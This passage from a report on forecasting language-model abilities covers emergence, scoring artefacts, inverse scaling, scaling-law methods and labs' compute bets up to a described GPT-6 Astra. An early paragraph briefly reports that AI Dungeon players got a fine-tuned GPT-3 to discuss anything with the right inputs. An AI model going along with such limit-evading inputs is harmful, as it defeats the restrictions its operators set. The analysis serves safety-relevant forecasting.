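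The Gopher result is the weakest evidence of a jump. DeepMind's next smaller version had 7.1 billion parameters and used about a fortieth of the compute, so the score could have risen steadily between the two. By contrast, Google's two programming models differed in size by only a factor of two, and the success rate had hardly changed over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

Ganguli and colleagues also pointed out that a developer may not know a model has an ability until someone asks for it. A lab can forecast scores only on tests that someone has thought to write. The makers of the game AI Dungeon, for example, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything.

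### Counting emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a chart, the score stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. Most of the team worked at Google, and two of them sorted all 210 tasks in the BIG-bench collection by hand:

- 67 tasks were emergent, 25 of them first appearing with GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA and 42 with PaLM
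- 58 improved smoothly with size
- 45 were flat, because no model did better than chance
- 40 fitted none of these descriptions, for instance because they had too few questions or because larger models did worse

A task's type was little help in predicting which group it would fall into. Some of the earliest examples of emergence were in arithmetic, but a relatively low share of the mathematical tasks were emergent. Wei and colleagues called the flat tasks prime candidates for future jumps but could not say when the jumps would come.

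Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* added to the list 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, seven other tasks and a dozen prompting or training methods that help only large models. This count makes emergence look more sudden than the evidence shows. For 44 of the MMLU subjects, the first model to succeed was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and the next smaller model had 7 billion parameters and about 1/66 of the compute. The ability appeared somewhere in that range, but it could have developed gradually.

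The model size at which an ability appears can also change. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA had scored near chance, though it had fewer parameters and used less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggested that better training text was one reason. Google researchers found that fine-tuning on written instructions helped only models of about 68 billion parameters or more, but another team soon got a similar effect with 11 billion. A lab that treats the size at which an ability first appeared as a safe limit may find a year later that smaller models have the ability too.

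Explanations for a model's failures can be just as unreliable. The GPT-3 team had suspected that GPT-3 scored no better than chance on WiC, the word-meaning test, because it processed text left to right. PaLM also processed text left to right, but its largest version scored above chance.

### One token at a time, or the whole answer

In the best-known objection, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (April 2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many jumps come from how researchers score answers. If an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

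| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

As p rises from 50% to 70%, the share of perfect answers barely rises. As p goes from 80% to 95%, that share jumps from 11% to 60%. Counting wrong tokens instead would show steady progress throughout. A test with few questions makes the jump look more sudden, because it can miss a small model's rare successes entirely.

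Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became smooth curves. When they kept the strict score but generated many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also produced jumps on purpose. Small image networks improved steadily at recognising handwritten digits as they grew, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when a network got credit only for classifying several images correctly in a row.

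The same arithmetic applies to the first example from Anthropic. If a three-digit sum needs three correct digits, 8% accuracy corresponds to about 43% per digit and 80% accuracy to about 93%. As the model grew to 13 times its original size, accuracy on whole answers rose tenfold, while accuracy per digit slightly more than doubled. This calculation assumes the digits are independent, which is only roughly true, but it makes the jump much less surprising.

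Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that counts only whether the model's top choice is correct. This figure is weaker evidence than their experiments, because both methods are common and we would need to know how often they also give smooth results. They conclude only that some of the claimed abilities "appear to be mirages", and do not deny that models can have emergent abilities.

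Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving while accuracy was still at chance. But they could not use this improvement to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply. The jumps also remained when they gave partial credit on three tasks that call for written answers. However, Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that two of the scores Wei's group used, BLEU and ROUGE, can drop sharply when a model makes slightly more mistakes.

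*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the question of whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks sudden under one score and gradual under another. For a lab deciding on a run, that question matters less than which score reflects what people will do with the model. A programmer and someone attacking a bank both need code that runs. If one wrong token ruins the program, p¹⁰ is the right measure, and the jump from 11% to 60% is a real change for both of them.

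The smooth curve in per-token accuracy, p, could still help with forecasting, because a lab that can predict p can calculate the success rate for a whole answer. But a small error in p produces a much larger error in that rate. If the lab predicts 95% per token and is off by two points, the success rate for ten tokens could be 48% or 74%. With 100 steps that all have to be right, 98% per step gives a success rate of 13% and 99.5% gives 61%. Agents that can detect and correct their mistakes do better, but then the lab also has to forecast how often they will detect them.

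### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

The ten-token argument explains little about multiple-choice tests, where answers are usually a single letter or a short phrase. Schaeffer and Koyejo returned to this problem with a larger group, including Schoelkopf, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They traced how a model's score is calculated from its predictions on 12 such tests, using five families of models.

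Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 1% and the most tempting wrong answer 0.5%, with the rest going to text that isn't among the options. A larger model doubles the right answer's probability to 2% but gives the wrong one 3%, so it gets the question wrong. Scaling laws for loss describe only how the right answer's probability rises.

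For each question, the researchers measured how closely the result correlated with training compute within a model family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they used only the probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when they compared that probability with the probabilities of the other options. Accuracy, which counts only the top choice, correlated with compute even less. The other tests showed the same pattern.

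This weakens the advice from 2023 to choose smoother scores. The Brier score, which gives a model credit for being nearly right, had removed LaMDA's jumps, but it could not restore the link with compute once the calculation included the wrong options. The researchers suggested fitting scaling laws for the wrong answers as well. A lab would then have to predict how much probability a model gives each likely wrong answer as it grows. Average scores over a whole test are easier to forecast than scores on single questions, because some of the forecasting errors cancel.

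### Trends that reverse

A forecaster can be more confident of a trend than of a jump and still get the direction wrong. McKenzie (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, analysed 11 tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize and suggested four causes of larger models' worse results:

1. The model repeats a sequence it has memorised instead of following the instructions.
2. It imitates bad patterns in its training text.
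3. The task contains an easier task, and the model does that one instead.
4. The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

Hindsight neglect, the betting task on which GPT-4 broke the earlier trend, fits the last cause. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered in still larger models. The third cause would explain this pattern. A small model can do neither the easy task nor the intended one, so it guesses. A medium-sized model has learned the easy task and confidently gives the answer to that one, while a large model understands which task is intended.

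Adding one worked example to the prompt turned all 11 downward trends flat or U-shaped. A lab should therefore not be reassured when a dangerous skill seems to decline as models grow. The decline may depend on how the testers worded the prompt, or a larger model may reverse it.

The problem persists in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 test problems on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. Their share varied by test, from 3.9% of the science and maths questions in MMLU to 11.3% of the yes-or-no questions in a reading test. On these problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because selecting problems on which large models did badly also selects some on which they did badly by chance. But the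 pattern appeared in four families of models from different developers.

Extra computation after training can also make models less accurate. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed so that models do worse when they reason for longer before answering.

### Forecasting from public models

Most researchers cannot afford to train a series of models just to fit a curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that others had already released. Their method has four steps:

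1. Collect the scores of many models on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used 77 models from 21 families.
2. Summarise each model's scores in three numbers. In their data, three numbers captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%.
3. Using only the weaker models, fit an S-shaped curve that relates these numbers to the score on a harder task.
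4. Use the curve to predict the stronger models' scores.

Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so a single curve based on compute fits them badly. Within each family, though, the general-ability score rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. They chose four tasks that Wei's group had labelled emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With so many models plotted, the jumps became smooth S-curves. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than those based on compute alone. In another test, they used the results of much weaker models to correctly predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent.

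Unlike OpenAI, they also published their formulas in advance, in May 2024. That September they compared the forecasts with results from 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the forecasts for the emergent tasks still held.

Predicting how a new model will do on a hard task this way, however, requires its scores on the easier tests, which exist only after training. A lab can estimate those scores from the trend in its own model family, but any errors in the estimate carry over to the prediction for the hard task. As with OpenAI's forecast for coding problems, there is also no way to fit the curve for a task that every model fails.

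### Fine-tuning small models to see ahead

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied that case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They also found evidence that some jumps are more than an effect of how answers are scored. On MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance still rose suddenly when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right and wrong answers.

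They described a jump with a simple formula:

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

While the pre-training loss is above E, the score stays at B, the level of guessing. Once the loss falls below E, the score rises linearly with slope A. The aim is to find E while every available model still scores at B.

Their idea was to fine-tune the small models on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a higher loss, so the jump comes earlier, and more examples bring it further forward. The team took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, fine-tuned each on different numbers of examples, and saw where the jump came each time. They then fitted a curve for how E depends on the number of examples D:

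E = k × (log D)^α + C

Finally, they extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

The team checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on all four tests the forecast of E was within 0.1 of the true value. To measure how far ahead the method works, the team left out more and more of the better-trained small models until the forecasts failed. On MMLU and school maths problems, the method could predict the jump from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but on CommonsenseQA and a grammar test it needed models trained with about half.

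Near a loss of 2, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes almost three times as much compute, according to the 2020 scaling law for compute. A forecast with an error of 0.1 could therefore count as successful even though the error was about as large as the distance ahead it was meant to predict. In many cases Snell and colleagues came much closer than that, so the method does better than its threshold for success suggests.

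They also tested the method on a harder case, a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. The three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of them. The method predicted that a model trained the same way would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion, so nobody has been able to check the prediction.

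To try this on a dangerous ability, a lab would have to collect examples of, say, successful cyberattacks and train a small model to imitate them. The team used at least a few hundred examples for each task. It suspected that fine-tuning might work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

### How often task-level laws hold

Published successes can make jumps in capability look more predictable than they are, because researchers choose which tasks to report. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how many of the 46 tasks in an earlier study followed a smooth, simple curve as the loss fell. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, performance got worse, went up and down, jumped, was noisy or showed no trend.

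Some trends also depended on seemingly minor details. The researchers compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4 text, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. Results on CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in another that offered fewer answer choices.

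The 39% is not a success rate for the leading labs. One of the two sets of models behind these comparisons stopped at 1 billion parameters, and Lourie and colleagues found that one test seemed to have no trend only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. A lab that trains its own series of models can also keep the text and the test format fixed. But it still has to check each task before trusting the curve, and it can do that only if its small models show some progress on the task.

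*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that loss and ability stay closely linked when the pre-training text stays the same, even if the developer changes the model's size or design. The link may not hold if a lab changes its mix of text between the small models and the large one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, cites a result in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks.

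*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a formula to predict how a model's accuracy will develop. The network was trained on the training histories of public models. On 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families it had not seen. But it needs the accuracy the model has reached so far, so it is more useful for monitoring a run than for deciding whether to start one. An average error of about 2 points could also include a few large misses, which matter most to a lab worried about jumps.

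### Reinforcement learning and dangerous abilities

All these methods are worse at predicting what happens after pre-training. A lab may predict a model's loss well and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at programming or planning. Ruan and colleagues could predict from small models how much prompting for step-by-step reasoning would help larger ones, but such prompting is applied to a finished model, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself.

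*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) starts from this uncertainty. Models that used similar amounts of compute can perform very differently, because later training can bring out hidden abilities. The method therefore estimates a high score that most models with a given amount of pre-training compute stay below, rather than a typical score. This is more useful for safety, because a lab wants to know what someone could eventually get out of a model. However, the estimate is based on existing models, and a better way of doing reinforcement learning could raise the level. The study also examines how stable the level is over time.

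Dangerous abilities are harder to forecast because they are hard to measure in the first place. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which some people attempt a harmful task with a model's help and others without it. The difference is called uplift, and such a study can take months, by which time the lab may have a new model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to estimate uplift from public tests:

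uplift ≈ β₁ × (score on test 1) + β₂ × (score on test 2) + …

Researchers would estimate the weights β from experiments on older models, then apply them to the new model's scores. Different tests may predict help with biology and help with hacking, so each danger would need its own formula. Data would be scarce, because fitting weights for ten tests requires results for more than ten models, and each result comes from a slow and expensive human experiment. Like the method of Ruan and colleagues, the formula also needs scores from an already trained model.

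*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the science of evaluating advanced models "not fully mature". It notes that some developers could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities in models they had already built. If a lab cannot tell whether its current model has an ability, it has no reliable point from which to extrapolate that ability to future models.

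### What a lab can forecast today

The distances in this table are ratios of training compute between the model a lab wants to predict and the largest model it used for the forecast.

| What the lab wants to know | Distance | Error | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training loss | 10,000 times (GPT-4) | very small, though OpenAI gave no figure | small models trained in the same way |
| Success on coding problems that small models sometimes solve | 1,000 times (GPT-4) | small for most groups of problems, too optimistic for the easiest | many attempts per problem and automatic checking |
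| When a model will first beat chance on a known task | 2 to 4 times | up to 0.1 in loss, or about a factor of three in compute | training examples for the task |
| Accuracy later in a run | the rest of the run | 2 percentage points on average | results from earlier in the run |
| Gains from new reinforcement learning methods | no established distance | unknown | |
| Abilities nobody has thought to test | none | | |

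The third row matters most for a known danger, but it covers smaller increases in compute than labs make between models. GPT-4 used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimate. Before an increase of that size, a lab can make a good forecast of the loss and a fair forecast of the model's average test results, but it cannot rule out that the model will learn to do something every earlier model failed at.

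A lab could make a better prediction once the run is under way. After using a quarter of the compute, its engineers could fine-tune a saved copy of the model on examples of a dangerous task and estimate whether the finished model would be able to do the task without fine-tuning. If they predicted that it would, the lab could stop the run and save the remaining three quarters of the compute. Forecasting this early has worked on two of the four tests tried so far, all with small models.

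## 2024–2026: Commitments made years ahead, from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's engineers planned GPT-4.5 around chips that were already on the way. "We kind of knew that we had a big new cluster coming online," one of them said in April 2025, in a recorded discussion between Altman and three of the model's builders. The quotation comes from Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, machine-generated notes on the recording. The hardware was therefore approved before the team knew exactly what it would train.

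Labs now usually commit to buying chips before they choose what to train on them. Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. A scaling law fitted to small models can still help a lab choose what to train, but it usually comes too late to settle whether to buy the chips. Labs base that decision on a guess about what customers will pay for in two years' time.

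### Planning GPT-4.5

The builders said they had begun about two years earlier, in the spring of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. They prepared for about a year before training started. For the last six to nine months of that year, the model's designers worked out the details with the designers of the computer system. They also did "a number of very large de-risking runs", according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated extracts from the discussion. For GPT-4, OpenAI had described only one test run, which produced GPT-3.5.

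The Deciphr notes describe the target as a model "10 times smarter" than GPT-4. Nobody can measure intelligence on such a scale, and the builders probably meant ten times the compute, counting efficiency gains as extra compute. One of them said that OpenAI's convention was for each whole number in the GPT series to represent a hundredfold increase. Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, so a tenfold increase counts as half a number. Under the 2020 scaling law, ten times the compute should lower the loss by about 11%.

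No single cluster had enough chips to train GPT-4.5, and OpenAI could not reuse the system that had trained GPT-4. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team had to spread the run over several clusters and change how its software tracked the state of the training. Google had already split PaLM's training between two pods in 2022.

### Faults during the run

OpenAI had called the GPT-4 run unusually stable, but it started GPT-4.5 with known problems unsolved because the engineers had to weigh each repair against the delay it would cause. The hardware was also new, and new chips fail most often in their first months, before engineers have learned their weaknesses. Early in the run, the team's status page showed an estimated training time of about two years. The estimate fell as the engineers fixed faults and sped up the software, and some changes made during the run helped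 more than expected.

The fault they remembered best was a rare crash, about once every hundred or thousand steps. Tootoonchian said it would have been easy to dismiss. The team also had several other problems that looked unrelated. The engineers voted on the likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. It was an error in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source software most labs use to build their training programs. Few users reach that part of the code, but OpenAI's run did. Once an engineer corrected the line, all the problems went away.

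Google's engineers had skipped past PaLM's loss spikes without finding out what caused them. That took little effort and worked, but a team that treats every symptom this way could leave a bug like OpenAI's in place for the whole run. Investigating every symptom isn't practical either. When Altman asked how often the run looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, a builder guessed about half the time. Another compared judging the noisy measurements to "reading tea leaves". An engineer who sees an alarming curve therefore has to decide whether to stop thousands of chips for something that may be harmless.

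In *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, Kantrowitz (2025) asked Chen about reports that the run had stopped and started several times. Chen said that OpenAI often halts a run, works out what is happening and restarts it, and had done so with GPT-4. So pausing partway through a run is ordinary engineering at OpenAI, at least when the purpose is to rescue the run.

### What ten times the compute bought

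Months before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, reporters heard that the model, code-named Orion, was disappointing. Digital Trends relayed a report in The Information, based on anonymous employees, that Orion's improvement over GPT-4 was "far smaller" than GPT-4's over GPT-3, and that Orion was not reliably better at coding. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had done at least two large runs, which each lasted months and fell short of what the researchers had hoped, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. Microsoft had expected the model by mid-2024.

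OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Asked that day whether returns from scaling were tailing off, Chen answered, "No, we are seeing the same returns." He said OpenAI had projected GPT-4.5's performance from earlier models and that the result matched the projection.

Chen and the anonymous employees could both be right. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3, and the 2020 scaling law predicts a 19% lower loss for an increase of that size. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, for which the law predicts an 11% lower loss. People who hoped for another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were therefore hoping for more than the law predicted.

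OpenAI may have encouraged that hope itself. Two former employees told Kahn (2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*) that Orion was originally meant to be GPT-5 but never showed the across-the-board improvement expected of a model with that name. Chen said OpenAI called it 4.5 because that was where it fell on the trend. But he was speaking on launch day, and the Wall Street Journal's sources also knew the project as GPT-5, so OpenAI probably chose the name late. OpenAI published no loss figures that would let outsiders check his claim about returns.

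Chen said that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, about 60% of the time for everyday uses and almost 70% for professional work. It also had more factual knowledge. But early users found it worse at mathematics, coding and logic than o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", then deleted the line within hours. The company charged developers 15 to 30 times as much as for GPT-4o and was not sure it would keep offering them the model.

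GPT-4.5's builders said they could still predict its loss, which they measured on OpenAI's internal code, as with GPT-4. Lockwood therefore goes too far in calling the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", if he means the curve for loss. OpenAI could not predict whether a lower loss would be worth the price. One builder said the model had "incredibly nuanced abilities" that nobody had foreseen, and the team was also surprised by how differently the various parts of their work scaled. OpenAI could not predict GPT-3's usefulness from its loss either, but by 2025, unlike in 2020, there was a cheaper way to get a better model.

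The builders also said that OpenAI had mostly been short of compute through GPT-4, but was short of data for parts of GPT-4.5. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"* reported Altman's version of this claim, which was about producing the best possible model. OpenAI still had too few chips to serve its customers, so in February it had made most subscribers wait a week for GPT-4.5.

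### Behemoth

Meta had a similar disappointment. In April 2025 it previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts Behemoth's training compute at more than three times GPT-4's, yet the model did not clearly beat the best models from other labs, most of which had used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

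Meta got some value from Behemoth by using it to help train the smaller Llama 4 models. Chen suggested that OpenAI could likewise use the knowledge in GPT-4.5 for its reasoning models. A lab can therefore recover part of the cost of a giant model that few people want to use. But this reuse also makes failure harder for outsiders to recognise, because a company can describe almost any unreleased model as a teacher for the next one.

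### Why OpenAI moved compute to reinforcement learning

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had probably trained it on less compute than GPT-4.5. No earlier GPT had used less than its predecessor. Epoch AI explains this by comparing what the next dollar would buy in each stage of training. For illustration, it takes $200 million as the cost of pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million as the cost of post-training, which covers everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning. The true total may have been more than twice as high, because Epoch also expects it to have been only slightly below the roughly $500 million that another model, Grok 4, cost. The argument needs only the ratio between the stages:

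1. Before late 2024, labs typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training.
2. With the methods behind the new reasoning models, tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pre-training.
3. Tripling a $200 million stage costs another $400 million, while tripling a $2 million stage costs another $4 million.

Epoch estimates that the new methods let a lab match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute, but warns that the estimate comes from limited data and varies with the test.

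OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch gives several likely reasons why it didn't. A larger model takes longer to work through each practice task, and every experiment on it costs more. OpenAI also needed many good practice tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been waiting for GPT-5 for nearly two years. By Epoch's account, OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released the result. This is a reconstruction by outsiders, but it fits what OpenAI's executives were saying. Chen had told Kantrowitz in February that GPT-5 could combine the two approaches.

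Labs were scaling reasoning training too fast for its gains to stay cheap for long. Epoch cites an estimate that labs could increase reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending that started at $2 million would reach $200 million in eight months and $2 billion in a year. Once post-training costs as much as pre-training, tripling it is expensive. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5.

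OpenAI's research spending did not fall when its final training run got smaller. Epoch estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. If GPT-4.5 cost $500 million, it took about a tenth of the 2024 total. For GPT-3, Amodei's group reportedly had more than half of OpenAI's compute. That share presumably includes trial runs, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to matter. In 2024 OpenAI could lose the whole cost of one final run and still have most of its research budget. By then, the total amount of computing capacity was a bigger gamble than any single run.

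### The evidence for scaling reinforcement learning

In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". He pointed to results that other companies had published for mathematics contests, where scores rose log-linearly with the length of training, so each tenfold increase in training added about the same number of points. He said that Anthropic found the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks, though he gave no figures.

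Patel objected that labs had published curves for pre-training over many orders of magnitude, while reinforcement learning had "no publicly known scaling law". He was right that the public evidence was much thinner, but researchers had begun to add to it. In October 2025, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, several of them at Meta, had published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods and found that success rates followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased. They used this curve to predict the results of a 100,000 GPU-hour run. An S-curve levels off, and a log-linear trend must eventually do so too, because no score can pass 100%. The ceiling depended on the method, and some methods that looked best with little compute were worse than others with more. A lab that relies on small experiments can therefore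 pick the wrong method for its largest run, much as labs that followed the 2020 scaling law picked the wrong model size.

A reinforcement learning curve has one advantage over a loss curve, because it measures success at a task rather than the prediction of text. But it covers only the training tasks and others very like them, which are mostly tasks that a computer can grade. A lab that spends billions on reinforcement learning is hoping that the skill will carry over to other kinds of task.

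Patel doubted this. He asked why companies were building practice tasks to teach models to use Slack and other office programs if the models would soon learn such things by themselves. Amodei compared these tasks to the web pages in GPT-2's training text, which OpenAI had chosen for their variety and not to teach particular facts. He expected reinforcement learning to work the same way as labs moved from contest mathematics to code and then to many other kinds of work, and he said models' skills were already carrying over to tasks that are hard to grade. He still had some doubt about work such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

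The analogy is reasonable, and Amodei watched the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2 firsthand. But he is basing expectations for one field on experience in another, as he did in 2017 when he extrapolated from speech to language.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its training run was the company's largest so far and used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data centre in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch's forecast of a year earlier was right. In *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, written for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 吕 (2026) reported that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company used those chips for pre-training. Kahn had written in 2025 that GPT-4.5 marked the end of the old method of ever larger pre-training. Eighteen months later, OpenAI had returned to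 pre-training on its largest scale yet and combined it with reinforcement learning.

The number of chips is a poor measure of the run without its length, which OpenAI has not published. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, identified the chips as his company's Grace Blackwell models in a post quoted by InfoQ (2026). Suppose that each did a million billion useful operations per second, a plausible rate for that generation, and that the run lasted three months, or 7.8 million seconds:

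100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That would be about 40 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out unfamiliar puzzles. It also reported that Astra's rate of invented answers was 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without dividing the credit among them. Brockman told Stratechery that the company was not discussing the model's architecture and that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. The results therefore show that the combination worked, but other labs can't tell from them whether the 100,000-chip pre-training run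 was the part worth copying.

OpenAI also gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training, for the first time. These models now do part of the curve-watching that Meta's five engineers did themselves during OPT-175B.

OpenAI had to choose the site long before the run. In September 2025, Epoch AI already described the Stargate buildings in Abilene, Texas, as coming into service in phases. Before Astra, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there on Oracle's cloud service, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. When Huang congratulated OpenAI on Astra, he announced that another 400,000 GPUs were "coming online next". Those GPUs were also ordered before anyone could know how well Astra would sell.

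### Being wrong by a year

Amodei explained to Patel what can go wrong with such orders. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years, to a rate of about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. In his example, a company trusts this trend and orders $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. Because the contracts last for years, it has committed $5 trillion. The table shows how its revenue at the end of 2027 would compare with the first year's bill.

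| What happens to revenue | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| It grows tenfold a year, as planned | $1 trillion | none |
| It comes in a fifth lower | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| It grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| The growth arrives a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

In the second case, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on earth" that could save the company, which could go bankrupt even if he were almost completely right about the technology.

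Patel argued that since Amodei expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses" within a year or two, and such AI would be worth trillions, he should buy all the compute he could get. Amodei replied that he was much less sure how quickly customers would pay for it. He thought trillions in revenue might follow the technology by a year or two, or conceivably by five. New drugs still need trials, and large companies take time to adopt new software. A researcher's confidence in scaling, even if correct, is therefore not enough to justify the purchase.

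He also argued that the last part of a large compute purchase adds little progress. A lab that puts 70% of its compute into research instead of 50% has 1.4 times as much to train with, which lowers the loss by less than 2% under the 2020 scaling law. He thought a lab spending $50 billion a year on research might do better to spend another $20 billion on serving customers than on more research.

Amodei said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some rivals. He said he had the impression that some of the others, which he did not name, "have not written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand their risks. "They're just doing stuff because it sounds cool," he said. He had an interest in saying so, since Anthropic competes with them for customers and investors, and he offered no evidence for it.

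Amodei did not disclose how much compute Anthropic had ordered. Patel estimated that the company might be paying about $100 billion a year for compute by 2027 or 2028, and Amodei answered that "these numbers are too small". Even $100 billion was about ten times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the start of 2026, so the company was counting on very fast growth too.

He said Anthropic had bought enough compute to support strong revenue growth, though not tenfold growth every year, and that things would have to go "pretty badly" before it was in financial trouble. It sells mainly to businesses, which he considers less fickle than consumers, and its better profit margins leave more room for a wrong guess.

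Amodei accepted the opposite risk, that Anthropic would have too little compute to meet customer demand. He also guessed that the company's growth would slow somewhat during 2026. How much of a slowdown Anthropic can withstand depends on when its payments fall due and whether it can cancel or resell capacity.

### OpenAI's case for building ahead

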